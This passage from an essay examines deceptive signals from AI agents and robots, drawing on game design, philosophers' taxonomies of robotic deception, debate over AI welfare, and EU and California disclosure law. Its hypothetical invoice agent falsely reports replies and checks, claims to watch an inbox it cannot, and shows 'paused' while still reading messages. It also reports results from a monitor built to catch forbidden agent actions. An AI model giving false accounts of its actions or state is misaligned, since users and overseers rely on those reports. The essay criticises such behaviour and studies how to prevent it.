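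Game designers also wrote the rules that their characters follow, while nobody wrote a rule that made the invoice agent obey the vendor's note. But an agent also includes ordinary code that opens files, records commands and sends emails, and a display that draws on this code can be as reliable as the light gem in *Thief*. Such a display can accurately report "Sent to one person at 14:02". An explanation like "I sent it because you seemed to be in a hurry" is much less reliable because it depends on the model's account of itself.

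Hossain and colleagues' monitor follows this division. It relies on a record of which files went into which others, not the agent's own account of what it did. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it cut the share of one agent's runs that included a forbidden action from 43.3% to 5.0%. The remaining failures call for caution, because a user who trusts the monitor will see no sign on the screen of a violation it misses.

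### Three kinds of robotic deception

Short says that players "actively want to believe" that characters have desires, even though they know the characters are only code. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions of computer games and speaking machines to stage magic. The comparison fits games well because players, like the audience at a magic show, have come to be fooled and lose nothing by it. But the user of the invoice agent hasn't agreed to be fooled about where the invoices are going.

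The philosopher John Danaher separates three things that a robot's signals can be false about. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, is writing about machines with bodies, but his categories also suit software:

- In external state deception, the false signal is about the outside world. The agent says that the auditor has replied when no reply has come.
- In superficial state deception, the machine seems to have a state or ability that it lacks. The agent says that it is keeping an eye on the inbox, but it has no way to do so.
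- In hidden state deception, the machine conceals something that it does have. The agent shows a "paused" symbol while it goes on reading the user's messages.

Danaher thinks the ordinary rules about lying cover the first kind, and that the hidden kind is the most serious because it amounts to betrayal. His example, taken from the legal scholar Margot Kaminsky and colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Leong and Selinger, in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, call such misuse of human-like features "dishonest anthropomorphism". According to Danaher, they worry that people respond automatically to eyes and faces, which leaves them open to surveillance and manipulation, and they want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

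Danaher also argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. We can't look inside a friend's mind, so we judge whether they care about us by how they act, and he thinks we should judge robots the same way. If a robot acts in every way as though it cares, nobody has better evidence that it doesn't. But painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, because the rest of its behaviour won't match them.

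This works better for affection than for abilities that someone depends on. An agent that promises to watch the inbox but doesn't will eventually miss a message, and on Danaher's view that inconsistency would show that the promise was false. By then, the user may have missed a deadline. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a machine can deceive people even if nobody meant it to, and that this is wrong when it leads to harm. A designer who never intended "keeping an eye on the inbox" to be taken literally would therefore still have a problem to fix.

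### The case for harmless cues

Other writers think critics are too suspicious of human-like signals. As Danaher reports, Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue that emotional cues mainly help two parties coordinate. People respond to a smile or a frown without first theorizing about what lies behind it, so the cue needn't give them a false belief. On this view, an agent that says "Sorry, that file was locked" is just being easy to work with. Alistair Isaac and Bridewell go further and defend some outright deception by robots when it serves a greater good, including getting along with people.

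*Humanizing Machines* (2025) treats human-like cues as something designers can increase or reduce to suit the user's goals. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) distinguish between users seeing human qualities in a machine (anthropomorphism) and developers building them in (anthropomimesis). This distinction helps to assign responsibility, because developers choose to make an agent apologise, for example, but did not build in the anger that a child may see in *Space Invaders*.

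Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, urged developers to be much more restrained in his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that companies could soon combine fluent language, memory, an apparent personality and claims of feeling into an AI that seems conscious. He saw no evidence that any AI was conscious, but he feared that many people would believe it anyway and begin to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He therefore wanted AI to present itself only as AI and to show as few signs of consciousness as possible.

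Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, a group that studies AI welfare, replied in TechCrunch that people can worry about both users' delusions and the welfare of AI systems. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed a different standard, also in 2025, under which an AI should prompt emotional reactions that suit its real capacities and moral status. This would rule out both building a charming program that fakes suffering and training a conscious system to hide its feelings. Suleyman's policy rules out only the first. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's standard is hard to apply because nobody can yet say with confidence which capacities for feeling, if any, a given system has.

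### What the law asks for

The law mostly deals with a simpler question, whether people know they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The user of the invoice agent surely knows it is AI, but the auditor who receives its email may not.

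California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to say clearly that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also give a reminder at least every three hours during a long conversation. The law exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, and programs used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. It therefore probably doesn't cover the invoice agent.

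A "You are talking to an AI" notice meets these duties, but it doesn't help a user decide whether "All totals checked" is true. Article 5 of the EU's Act does ban deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

### Which signals may be exaggerated?

Designers need a rule that also covers the smaller signals. One that fits both the games and the invoice agent is that a signal must reflect a real state if a user could reasonably act on it and lose something because it was false. Designers may make such a signal louder, larger or slower than the state it reflects, as Bungie did with the Grunts' panic, as long as the exaggeration wouldn't change the user's decision. They may invent a signal only if nobody would act on it.

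| Signal from the agent | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| "Good morning!" | Nothing |
| A full-screen red warning before it deletes a folder | It really is about to delete the folder, and the user can't easily undo this |
| "All totals checked" | The software has a record of the checks |
| A "thinking" animation | The agent is still working on the answer |
| "Paused" | It has stopped reading as well as writing |
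| "I'm worried about this payment" | A check on the payment has failed or raised a doubt |

Even the animation belongs on the list, because a fake pause could persuade a user that the agent had taken care over an answer. Takayama and colleagues' robot similarly made viewers more confident by seeming to think first.

An agent can say "I'm worried" about a payment without feeling anything, because the user only needs to know that there is a reason to look at it. "I missed you" from a companion chatbot is harder to allow. Some users will stay longer or pay for another month because of it, and no check in the software could show that it is true.

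The rule is stricter for agents than for games because a game's designer can make a false signal come true, as with the reinforcements in *F.E.A.R.* If the invoice agent falsely says it has asked a colleague to check the totals, its designer can't make that true.
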